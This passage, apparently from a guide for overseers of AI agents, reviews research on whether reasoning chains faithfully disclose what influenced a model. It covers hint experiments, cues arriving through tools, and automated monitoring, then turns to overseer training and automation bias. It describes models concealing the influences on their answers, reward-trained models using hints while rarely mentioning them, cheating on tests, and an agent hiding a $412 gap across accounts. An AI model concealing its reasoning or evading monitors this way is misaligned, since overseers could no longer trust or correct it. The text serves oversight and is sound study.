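To measure faithfulness, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer, so that they can see whether the chain mentions it. The usual method is to supply the influence themselves:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is D."
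3. Keep the case only if the model now answers D.
4. Read the chain of thought from the run with the hint, and record whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness score is the share of the kept cases in which the chain acknowledges the hint. Only the hint changed between the two runs, so it probably caused the switch. A chain that argues for D entirely from the subject matter omits this probable cause. Some models would have switched to D by chance, so the method is not perfect, but it gives much better evidence of the cause than reading the chain alone.

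Recent work starts from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge what changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a chain's length and detail are not evidence that it is faithful. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

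Young then ran the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions from two academic benchmarks. Five of the six hints were in words, and these changed the models' answers to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the chain as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to model size.

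The kind of hint mattered a great deal.

| What the hint told the model | Share of chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data listed this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

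The two least acknowledged influences are common in office work. An agent may repeat a decision because it finds the same decision in its notes, or favour a supplier because a director recommended it. The results come from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from office work, but they give overseers a reason to be particularly careful when the trace contains an earlier decision or a senior person's opinion.

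The faithfulness scores of 25 per cent in 2025 and 70 per cent in 2026 do not show that faithfulness rose, because the same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 39 per cent in the earlier experiment and 74.8 per cent in Young's. Young offers three likely reasons for the difference: the newer hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the provider may have updated the model.

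The choice of judge alone can change the result considerably. Young also scored the same chains by searching for words such as "professor" and asking a panel of language models only about chains without them. For the expert's hint, this method rated 97.3 per cent of chains as faithful. Sonnet, which judged whether the answer depended on the hint, rated only 53.9 per cent as faithful. Nearly all the chains apparently mentioned the professor, but many then presented the answer as the model's own work. An overseer who sees a director's email in the chain may likewise wrongly assume that the agent has fully explained how the email affected its decision.

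Faithfulness can also depend on whether the hint is helpful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. This result is mildly reassuring for someone who mainly wants to catch errors, but the study tested only one model on one type of puzzle.

The experiment is also limited because it discards every case in which the answer stayed the same. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67 to 76 per cent of cases. Many models didn't mention the cue in these cases either, so a reader of the chain couldn't tell whether the cue had no effect or the model considered it and rejected it.

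### Influences that arrive through a tool

Most hint experiments put the hint in the user's message, but agents get much of their information through tools, including emails, customer records and their own stored notes. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hint's location matters.

Researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also received a cue about the user's views, sometimes in the user's message and sometimes, in the same words, in a tool's output. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's political leanings or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

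The researchers kept cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the cue. When an answer followed the user's views, they checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor it, which is a stricter test than looking for a mention of the cue. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material.

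This makes agents harder to oversee. Suppose the payments agent searches a mailbox for an invoice and finds several messages in which the finance director complains about late payments to one supplier. Nobody has told the agent to pay that supplier first, but it might do so because of the complaints. They would be an indirect influence that came through a tool, the combination that the models in this study disclosed least often.

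The study's cues concerned opinions, and its results may not apply to payments. The researchers also wrote the tool call and its result into the transcript, so the models did not start the search. With a second judge, from a different developer, disclosure rates were higher but the main pattern was the same.

Gema and colleagues instructed models to attribute every relevant piece of information and state how it shaped the answer. The gap in undisclosed influence between tool results and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about cues in the user's message, so the change was little improvement. An organisation can still ask its agents to cite sources, since citations make facts easier to check, but it can't assume that the list is complete.

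Gema and colleagues also tested whether a reader could detect the influence in some other way. They had GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, score transcripts from eight of the models for signs that the answer had followed the user's views. In 71 to 73 per cent of comparisons, it gave the transcript in which this had happened a higher score than the one in which it hadn't. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

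Most of that success came from reading the request, the cue and the answer. Adding the chain of thought improved the result by only 1 or 2 percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, gained 2 to 3 points from the chain of thought in every condition. The study did not test human readers, but it suggests that an overseer with limited time may learn more from the material an agent retrieved than from its chain of thought about that material.

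### What reasoning summaries and final reports leave out

Overseers often can't read the chain of thought itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show only a summary of the reasoning for many of their newer models, and the summary may add distortions to any omissions in the original.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a summary of a chain of thought can remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction. It may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add unsupported claims. An explanation written for the user can depart further from the reasoning, because it may be meant to sound clear or persuasive. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

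Suppose the payments agent's chain of thought contains this passage: "The invoice is for $4,180 but the purchase order is for $3,180. Maybe there was a second delivery? I can't find one. I'll go with the invoice." A summary might read, "Compared the invoice with the purchase order and settled on the amount to pay." That is true, but it omits the $1,000 difference and the agent's failure to find a second delivery, the two facts an overseer most needs.

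The evidence is better on differences between the chain of thought and the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched both for words connected with the hint, using 10,506 cases from the hint experiment in which a model had chosen the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the chain and the answer | 32.4% |
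| Only in the chain | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of the cases, compared with about one-eighth for someone who read the chains. The difference varied greatly between models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used words referring to the hint in 93 per cent of its chains and in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B usually repeated them in its answers. These figures probably overstate how often the chains acknowledged the hint, because a word search counts mentions rather than real acknowledgements.

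An overseer who can open the raw chain should read it for important decisions rather than rely on the final report. A summary can still show where the agent had difficulty, but it may leave out the agent's doubts. The screen may label either version "Reasoning", so it is worth asking the supplier which one it shows.

### How well people read a chain

Even a complete chain of thought doesn't help much if overseers misunderstand it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which parts of a chain influenced later parts.

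Researchers had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 easy arithmetic problems. They then removed one sentence at a time from a chain of thought and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, the removed sentence had influenced the original.

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then viewed the chains. In each of 50 questions, they saw a sentence and four earlier ones, and had to choose which of the four had influenced the later sentence. They also saw how the later sentence would have begun without the influential one. They chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48 per cent.

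One problem was about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The later sentence in the chain was "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might reasonably choose the earlier sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 metres, as the one that led to it. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The model could presumably still find the distance in the original problem without the restatement, but when the remark about breaking it down was missing, it began looking for something else.

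Participants with a background in science or technology did no better than the others, and neither did frequent users of AI. People were no more accurate on questions they spent longer on. Asking a group would not have helped much either, because at least half the participants agreed on an answer in 25 of the 50 questions, and that answer was right only 40 per cent of the time. Participants were more accurate with DeepSeek-R1 (37.8 per cent) than with Qwen3-32B (20.9 per cent).

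The test is narrow. Nobody had to say whether the arithmetic was right, and an overseer can recognise a false statement without knowing what influenced it. Removing one sentence also misses influences that appear in two places, because the model can use the remaining copy. A rewritten sentence may differ in meaning only because the model has changed the order of its work. But the result is still a good reason for overseers to distrust their own account of how an agent got from an invoice to a payment, even when they find that account convincing.

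Reading a model's reasoning may not help people judge whether its answer is right. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged a model's answers to competition mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. The students were right 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the model's justification. There is no sign that the justifications helped, though the sample is too small to show that they did harm.

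Seeing the justification did help language models that had to judge quickly, without working through the problem. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 85 per cent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a justification is most useful when it contains information the reader wouldn't otherwise have. The students could do the mathematics themselves, so they had less to gain. Overseers who know the work should therefore form their own view before reading the chain of thought, as they would before reading a plan.

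Overseers may find it harder to catch a better model's mistakes by reading its justifications. In tests with automated judges, Zhu and colleagues found that justifications from more accurate models were generally less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because those models justified their wrong answers more convincingly.

### When the text is more informative

Most of these hints were very easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is D" can choose D without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that a model's chain of thought can be highly informative when the model can't do the task without it.

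METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) summarises research in which models received clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. Some clues were complicated enough that the model needed to reason in writing to use them. When a model used one of these clues, its chain of thought almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had done so, probably because the model had to write down intermediate results to use them later.

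The payments agent that had to close accounts with a $412 gap shows the difference. It could record the whole sum under "miscellaneous" without any calculation, so its chain of thought might not mention it. Spreading the $412 over nine accounts without making any of them look unusual takes a lot of arithmetic, and the agent would probably have to do some of it in its chain of thought, where an overseer could find it.

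METR also reports that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating in its tests. So chains of thought have already helped people discover real misbehaviour, and it would be a mistake for an organisation to ignore them just because they are sometimes incomplete. But METR's results concern automated monitors rather than busy people. Whether a task needs written reasoning also depends on the model, since a more capable one may be able to do internally what an older one had to write out.

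METR's argument is mainly about monitorability, the degree to which a reader can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought, whether or not the text is faithful. A chain that misdescribes some of the model's reasons can still reveal that the model skipped a check. Readers who can't recognise the errors in a chain will get little help from it, even if it is faithful.

Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-14B, a fairly small open model, to look for security flaws in code. When they altered the part of its internal activity associated with identifying flaws, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they made similar random changes. This is modest evidence that the reasoning about flaws in its chain of thought was connected with its decisions.

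A jury of three OpenAI models then judged DeepSeek-14B's analyses. The jury had the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and the correct answer, but it was right only 42 per cent of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have been right 53 per cent of the time. In tests on three models, the jury identified only four of the 34 incorrect analyses.

In one case, DeepSeek-14B generated the false claim that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would cause a program to write beyond its allotted memory. This couldn't happen because all the relevant functions stop at the same null character. The jury accepted the claim, but two human reviewers rejected it. The error was visible in the text, but finding it required knowledge of the programming language.

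Li and colleagues also studied answers that changed because of a hint from an authority. In a small set of cases, a monitor correctly separated the changed answers from the unchanged ones. It did so even though nobody could confirm that the chain of thought was faithful, because seven analyses of the model's internal activity failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. However, a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so this example doesn't show that the chain of thought helped.

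An overseer usually needs monitorability more than faithfulness. For example, an overseer only needs to notice that something is wrong with a payment to stop it. Monitorability can change when an organisation switches to a new model. In 2026, OpenAI reported in its model card for GPT-6 Astra a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). OpenAI says preserving monitorability remains a core goal of its research.

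### How much reassurance a clean chain provides

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and 100 of them use a bad shortcut, such as copying an amount from last month's invoice. The shortcut appears in the chain of thought for 25 of those 100 actions. The overseer reads every chain, and none includes a shortcut the agent didn't take.

The overseer finds 25 of the 100 bad actions. The other 75 have clean chains of thought, as do all 900 good actions, so an action with a clean chain still has a 7.7 per cent chance (75 in 975) of being bad. That is only slightly lower than the 10 per cent chance before the overseer read anything.

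If the chain discloses the shortcut 90 per cent of the time, only 10 bad actions have a clean chain. The risk that an action with a clean chain is bad is then 10 in 910, or 1.1 per cent.

| Share of shortcuts that the chain discloses | Bad actions with a clean chain | Risk when the chain is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 of 1,000 | 10.0% |
| 25% | 75 of 975 | 7.7% |
| 50% | 50 of 950 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10 of 910 | 1.1% |

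For any other case, let r be the share of actions that rest on a shortcut and d the share of shortcuts that the chain discloses. The risk that remains after a clean chain is

r(1 − d) / (1 − rd).

When shortcuts are rare, the denominator is close to 1, so a chain that discloses no shortcut reduces the risk of one by a proportion roughly equal to the disclosure rate. If 1 per cent of actions rest on a shortcut and the chain discloses a quarter of them, the risk for an action with no disclosed shortcut falls from 1 per cent to about 0.75 per cent.

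The overseer also has to notice the disclosure. If the agent discloses 90 per cent of its shortcuts in its chain of thought, but the overseer skims a long trace and notices only half of those disclosures, the overseer finds 45 bad actions and misses 55. Of the 955 actions that seem clean, 5.8 per cent are then bad, so most of the benefit is lost even though the chain is very informative.

Finding something suspicious changes the risk much more, but doesn't prove that the action is bad. Agents often consider a shortcut and then do the work properly. Suppose this makes the chain of thought look suspicious for 5 per cent of the good actions, or 45 of the 900. With a disclosure rate of 25 per cent, the overseer would flag 70 actions, of which 25 are bad. The risk for a flagged action is 36 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent for one with a clean chain. Flagged actions are therefore well worth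 checking, but an overseer who rejected all 70 without doing so would reject 45 good ones.

An organisation can roughly estimate how often its agent's chain of thought discloses the cause of an error by reviewing past errors. If it knows what caused 40 of them, it can count how many of those chains mentioned the cause. It should include errors discovered in other ways, such as through customer complaints, because counting only those that overseers found by reading the chain will make the rate look far too high. Rates from the hint experiments can't simply be applied to its agent, because they come from models answering multiple-choice questions, range from 25 to 90 per cent, and depend on the hint and the judge. If an organisation has no estimate of its own, it is safer to treat a clean chain as weak evidence that the agent made no error.

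### Using the chain in a review

An overseer should investigate any problem that appears in a chain of thought, be only slightly reassured when none appears, and check factual claims against the tool results. A single chain of thought may require all three. For example, the payments agent's chain of thought might contain the following.

| In the chain of thought | What the overseer should do |
|---|---|
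| "The bank details match last month's." | Compare the two account numbers in the tool results. |
| "I can't find the purchase order, so I'll assume the amount is right." | Hold the payment until someone finds the order. |
| "I'm paying this first because it is overdue." | Check the due date, but don't treat this as proof of the reason. |
| Nothing about an email the agent opened, in which the supplier demanded immediate payment | Consider whether the payment is right regardless of the email. |

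An overseer with little time can first search the chain of thought for words that suggest doubt or improvisation, such as "assume", "probably", "can't find" and "estimate". These words often lead to the point where the agent ran out of evidence. Such a search could help in cases like that of the aquarium agent that estimated a youth ticket price. The tool results still need checking even if the search finds nothing.

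Factual claims in a chain of thought are the easiest to check, because the overseer doesn't need to know whether they influenced the agent. If the agent writes that two account numbers match, for example, the overseer can compare them.

If an overseer asks an agent afterwards why it acted, the agent generates new text of the same kind as its chain of thought. This can be useful, since the agent may point to a document the overseer missed. But the answer isn't a record of the original computation, so the agent hasn't confirmed a reason by giving it twice.

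If a payment is due and the supplier, account and amount are right, the agent's true reason for making it usually matters little to the overseer. The reason matters more when the same action could be fair or unfair depending on why the agent took it. For example, a recruitment agent may reject a 58-year-old applicant and write only about a missing qualification. Even if the applicant lacks the qualification, age may have played a part, because the agent might have overlooked the same gap in someone younger.

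The overseer can test this with a version of the hint experiment, changing only the dates that reveal the applicant's age and rerunning the application in a test copy of the system. Because agents can be inconsistent, both versions need many runs, preferably with several applicants. If the agent rejects the versions that make the applicant older clearly more often, age is affecting its decisions, even if no chain of thought mentions it.

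## Training exercises and how well they work

An overseer may know that agents apply expired policies and report checks they never made, yet still miss these errors in a trace and approve a bad payment. Overseers can practise finding such errors on cases whose answers the trainer already knows.

### A practice session

Suppose the payments agent proposes to pay a printing firm $2,640 for invoice INV-1187. The trace shows that the agent matched the invoice to a purchase order, compared the bank details, searched past payments for "INV-1187" and found nothing. Its final report reads "No duplicate found". In fact, the company paid this invoice three weeks ago, but the search missed the payment because a clerk had recorded the number as "1187".

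The trainee receives the request, the agent's standing instructions and the trace, and can search a test copy of the payment records. At first, the trainer hides the chain of thought and the final report. The trainee then answers four questions in writing, finishing each before starting the next.

| Question | A useful answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| What could be wrong? | We may have paid this invoice already. | The payment might be incorrect. |
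| Which check would show it? | Search this supplier's past payments by amount. | Repeat the agent's search. |
| What does the result mean? | The earlier $2,640 payment, marked "1187", is probably for this invoice. | The numbers differ, so it was another invoice. |
| What should happen now? | Hold the payment and ask the supplier what we owe. | Approve it. |

The trainer then reveals the truth and finds the first question that the trainee answered badly. A trainee who never thought of a duplicate payment needs to learn about that error, while one who found the earlier payment and explained it away needs practice in interpreting evidence. Marking both "wrong" would hide this difference. The questions follow the stages at which participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study lost track of silent defects.

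The next case should look almost the same but have a different answer. For example, the purchase order covers two deliveries at $2,640 each, both have arrived, and the company has paid for only one, so the agent is right to pay. Without a case like this, the trainee may learn to reject any payment that matches an earlier one.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar sequence, designed for people who use an AI system to look for traffic lights in blurred road photographs. Users first try a few photographs alone and read a short card about the system, from which they learn, for example, that it is right 78 per cent of the time overall but only 62 per cent when the picture contains one to four traffic lights. In each lesson, users judge one photograph with the system's answer available and learn whether they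 and the system were right. They then see the general rule that the photograph illustrates and other examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

A general rule is hard to write because it has to make clear where it stops applying. Mozannar and colleagues had a language model describe each group of photographs, then revise the description after seeing similar photographs from outside the group. In one example, the description changed from highways at night to uncongested highways at night. A trainer can do the same by hand. "The agent misses duplicates" is too vague to help much, but an overseer who reads "the agent misses duplicates when someone has recorded the invoice number in a different format" knows when to search by amount.

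In a calculation on the road photographs, a person who followed ten such rules perfectly would be wrong in 17.8 per cent of cases. According to the card, the AI system alone was wrong 22 per cent of the time and people alone 28 per cent. Real trainees will forget or misapply some rules, so their improvement will probably be smaller. Other methods of grouping the photographs gave error rates of about 19 per cent, so it may not matter much if a trainer's groups are imperfect.

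### Choosing the cases and the feedback

Errors from the organisation's own agent make realistic training cases. But the organisation only knows about the errors somebody caught, so a course based on them may give too little practice with the errors people miss. Customer complaints and audits can supply some of those, and trainers can construct others by changing a correct run.

A constructed error has to carry through the whole trace. If the trainer changes the account number on an invoice but leaves the old number in the later tool call, trainees will see a mismatch that the real error would not have produced. They may learn to spot the trainer's edits instead of the agent's mistakes. Cases presented as correct need just as much care, or the trainer may mark someone wrong for finding a real error in one of them.

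Correct cases also show whether trainees are getting better at spotting errors or just rejecting more work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants judged an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing projects, three of which contained deliberate errors. The researchers counted wrongly accepted work separately from wrongly rejected work. Participants were generally less accurate on the projects with errors, so a single score for all five would have made them look better at finding errors than they were.

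The trainee should judge the agent's action without the chain of thought, then read it and judge again. The trainer can then see whether reading it helped or led the trainee to drop a justified objection. Some cases should pair a wrong action with sensible reasoning, and others a correct action with hesitant reasoning. Otherwise, trainees may learn to judge the agent's tone rather than its actions.

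Immediate feedback is best at first, while trainees still remember why they chose a check. Later, the trainer can hold back the answers until the end of a block of ten cases, so that trainees get used to deciding without knowing how well they are doing, as they will often have to at work. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that people mostly consult language models about things they don't already know, which makes errors hard for them to notice. The study's hypothesis was that people would adjust less to the quality of an AI system's advice when nobody told them whether each answer was right.

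How often to repeat the exercises is largely a matter of judgement. A reasonable approach is to wait a few days, then give trainees a new case of any type they missed, and to run a short session whenever the agent, its tools or the policy changes. Long sessions are probably a poor use of time, because tired trainees will practise checking carelessly. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to rotate overseers and train them to recognise signs of fatigue, but don't report a trial of either measure.

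### General courses on AI

Many organisations will consider a general course on AI before they build practice cases. These courses typically explain how language models work, what they do well and badly, how to write requests and why users should check the answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who had taken such a course.

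The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The other half received recommendations without these errors. Reviewers who didn't know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps.

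Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a likely range of 8.3 to 19.7. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases for physicians who received the flawed recommendations and 90.5 per cent for the others.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors reduced scores on the other three by about 28 points. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on physicians who read the advice may have been larger.

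Wrong advice still influenced physicians in the trial after 20 hours of general training. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because all of them had taken it, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's protocol, says the aim was to measure automation bias, which didn't require an untrained group.

General training may still have other benefits. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that AI support may improve doctors' diagnoses more when they also receive AI-literacy training. But doctors can make better use of good advice without getting better at noticing errors, so an organisation that wants overseers to catch errors needs evidence on whether training improves error detection itself.

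A course can also include practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, then did a diagnostic exercise in a web application with a built-in chatbot. Adding an exercise is closer to what overseers need than a lecture alone, provided the exercise includes wrong answers and shows students which ones they accepted.

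### Warnings about automation bias

A warning can be a single sentence on the screen, so it is much cheaper than a course. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on wrong AI advice and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study it reviewed, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, measures that drew attention to the source of the information made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

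The second result should worry trainers, because an overseer can become more sceptical without getting better at checking answers. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. At work, a more sceptical overseer might delay more good payments and still let the bad ones through. However, the study measured beliefs and willingness to share claims, not payment decisions.

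More detailed warnings may work better. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on several older experiments, describes a test of three kinds of instruction. In the test, 144 students flew simulated flights, alone or in pairs. A computer aid told them when to respond to their gauges and map, but it gave six wrong directions and failed to mention another six events. The students all knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

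| What participants learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| People tend to follow wrong instructions and miss events the aid doesn't mention; how to avoid both; they must check | 2.59 |

Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Ordering people to check didn't make a reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or having a second person in the crew. Participants missed an average of 1.85 out of six events when the aid was silent, and none of the training reduced that number.

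The third group's training warned about bias but also described two specific errors and how to prevent them. That extra detail may be why it helped. The group still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, although the right answer was on the same screen. Skitka focused on wrong instructions followed and events missed, so the comparison doesn't show whether the training also led people to ignore more correct instructions.

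Another experiment in the report shows that people can underestimate an aid's accuracy and still follow most of its errors. Students who used the aid thought its instructions were correct about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. On average, they followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

Some people already know that they aren't checking enough. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, and one blamed a lack of discipline rather than a lack of awareness. This person would learn nothing new from a warning, but practice might at least make a specific check familiar enough to use without much effort.

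### Experiencing the error in practice

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people about failures with letting them experience some. The researchers trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and later excluded one who hadn't followed the instructions. The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they learned to use a computer aid that raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended a repair.

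The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then detected all ten faults in the training. For the other half, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter gave feedback after each 20-minute unit on which faults the students had found.

All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Eighty per cent of the students who had only received the warning failed to respond to the tenth fault in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses in training. The second group also looked up system readings more often while everything seemed normal, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the first group.

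The difference had almost disappeared by the time the aid missed another fault. This time, 22 per cent of the warned group failed to respond, compared with 18 per cent of the others. The warned group had apparently learned from a single failure during the test much of what the others had learned in training. This is encouraging for anyone who has to keep a course short, although the groups were tiny and both failures came in the same session.

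Finally, the aid detected a fault but diagnosed it wrongly. About three-quarters of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the two groups. Practice with missed alarms had not helped students with wrong diagnoses. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues describe, had a similar result. Students who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only received a warning, but they did no more checking than the others when the aid reported nothing.

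Practice with the duplicate invoice may therefore make overseers better at finding duplicates without making them better at noticing an expired policy or a required step that the agent skipped. Courses on agents need separate cases for each important failure mode. They also need cases in which the agent should have raised a problem and didn't, because the trace shows a wrong action but may contain nothing that draws attention to a missing one.

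Students who recognised that the diagnosis was wrong had looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who accepted it. But about a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at every reading that would have shown it was wrong. The session therefore needs a question about what the result means, as well as one about which check to make.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments did reduce errors, so most of the apparent disagreement is over the word "prevented". With Skitka's best instructions, participants followed about a third fewer of the automation's wrong instructions. Bahner and colleagues' training greatly reduced missed faults, but only for the failure that students had practised. An organisation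 can reasonably expect training to reduce some errors, but shouldn't rely on it to eliminate them.

There is therefore better evidence for having people practise on a particular error than for warning them about it. Bahner and colleagues did not measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so we don't know whether practice also raises false alarms. Dissanayake and colleagues studied people working with a real coding agent and found that they resolved more silent defects after seeing their results, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether seeing the results caused the improvement.

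### Describing where the AI fails

Trainers can also tell people where the system tends to go wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 225 people recruited online, 16 of whom were later excluded. Participants spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI system's answers, and 25 saw the answers plus, on types of case the system handled badly, a description of its accuracy on that type (for example, that it was right only 20 per cent of the time).

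The descriptions were associated with higher accuracy for hotel reviews and birds. For birds, people with descriptions did better than people alone or the AI alone. For reviews, people with descriptions were 6 to 22 percentage points more accurate than people who worked without AI, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answers. The comparison with people who saw only the answers matters most for training, and its result may reflect the small groups. Blanchard and colleagues summarise the study as showing improvements in all three tasks, which is more favourable than the accuracy results.

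The researchers controlled the AI's answers and placed seven of its eight errors among the ten cases with descriptions. Someone who distrusted the system whenever a description appeared would have been right in seven of those ten cases. Agents' errors are rarely so concentrated. If an agent gets 10 per cent of refunds wrong, an overseer who knows this has reason to check refunds, but rejecting them all would be a mistake 90 per cent of the time.

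Participants saw the descriptions while they worked, which may be an advantage over having to remember them from a course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, also gave participants help while they made decisions. The physicians evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians, with a likely range of 1.4 to 13.9.

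The traffic light did part of the detecting for physicians, so they might not have kept the improvement without it. The trial also didn't test the two cues separately. Still, it suggests that organisations shouldn't ask overseers to memorise anything the screen could reliably show them. Training can then concentrate on what the screen can't show, such as whether two payments of $2,640 are for the same delivery.

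Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be short, suggest what to do, and cover only errors that are common or serious. The same advice suits a course. Trainees would probably benefit more from understanding five failure modes and a check for each than from a list of 40 that they won't remember.

### Why rare errors are harder to find

Errors are usually far more common in practice cases than in real work. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half the cases that one group saw, and Bahner and colleagues put them in two of the ten training faults for one group. A payments agent might get one payment in 50 wrong, or fewer.

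People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have found this in visual-search experiments, where people look for a target among other objects. Newly trained airport security screeners also miss a larger share of weapons in X-ray images when few bags contain one.

One reason is that people stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. One AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed examined a system's work closely at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

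The other reason is that people want stronger evidence before they reject something. This can happen even to an overseer who never gets tired or careless, as a simple model from signal detection theory shows. Suppose the overseer forms an impression of how suspicious each payment is. The impressions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 for correct payments and 2 for wrong ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The overseer rejects every payment above a certain threshold. If a miss costs as much as a false alarm, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes is

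1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / p),

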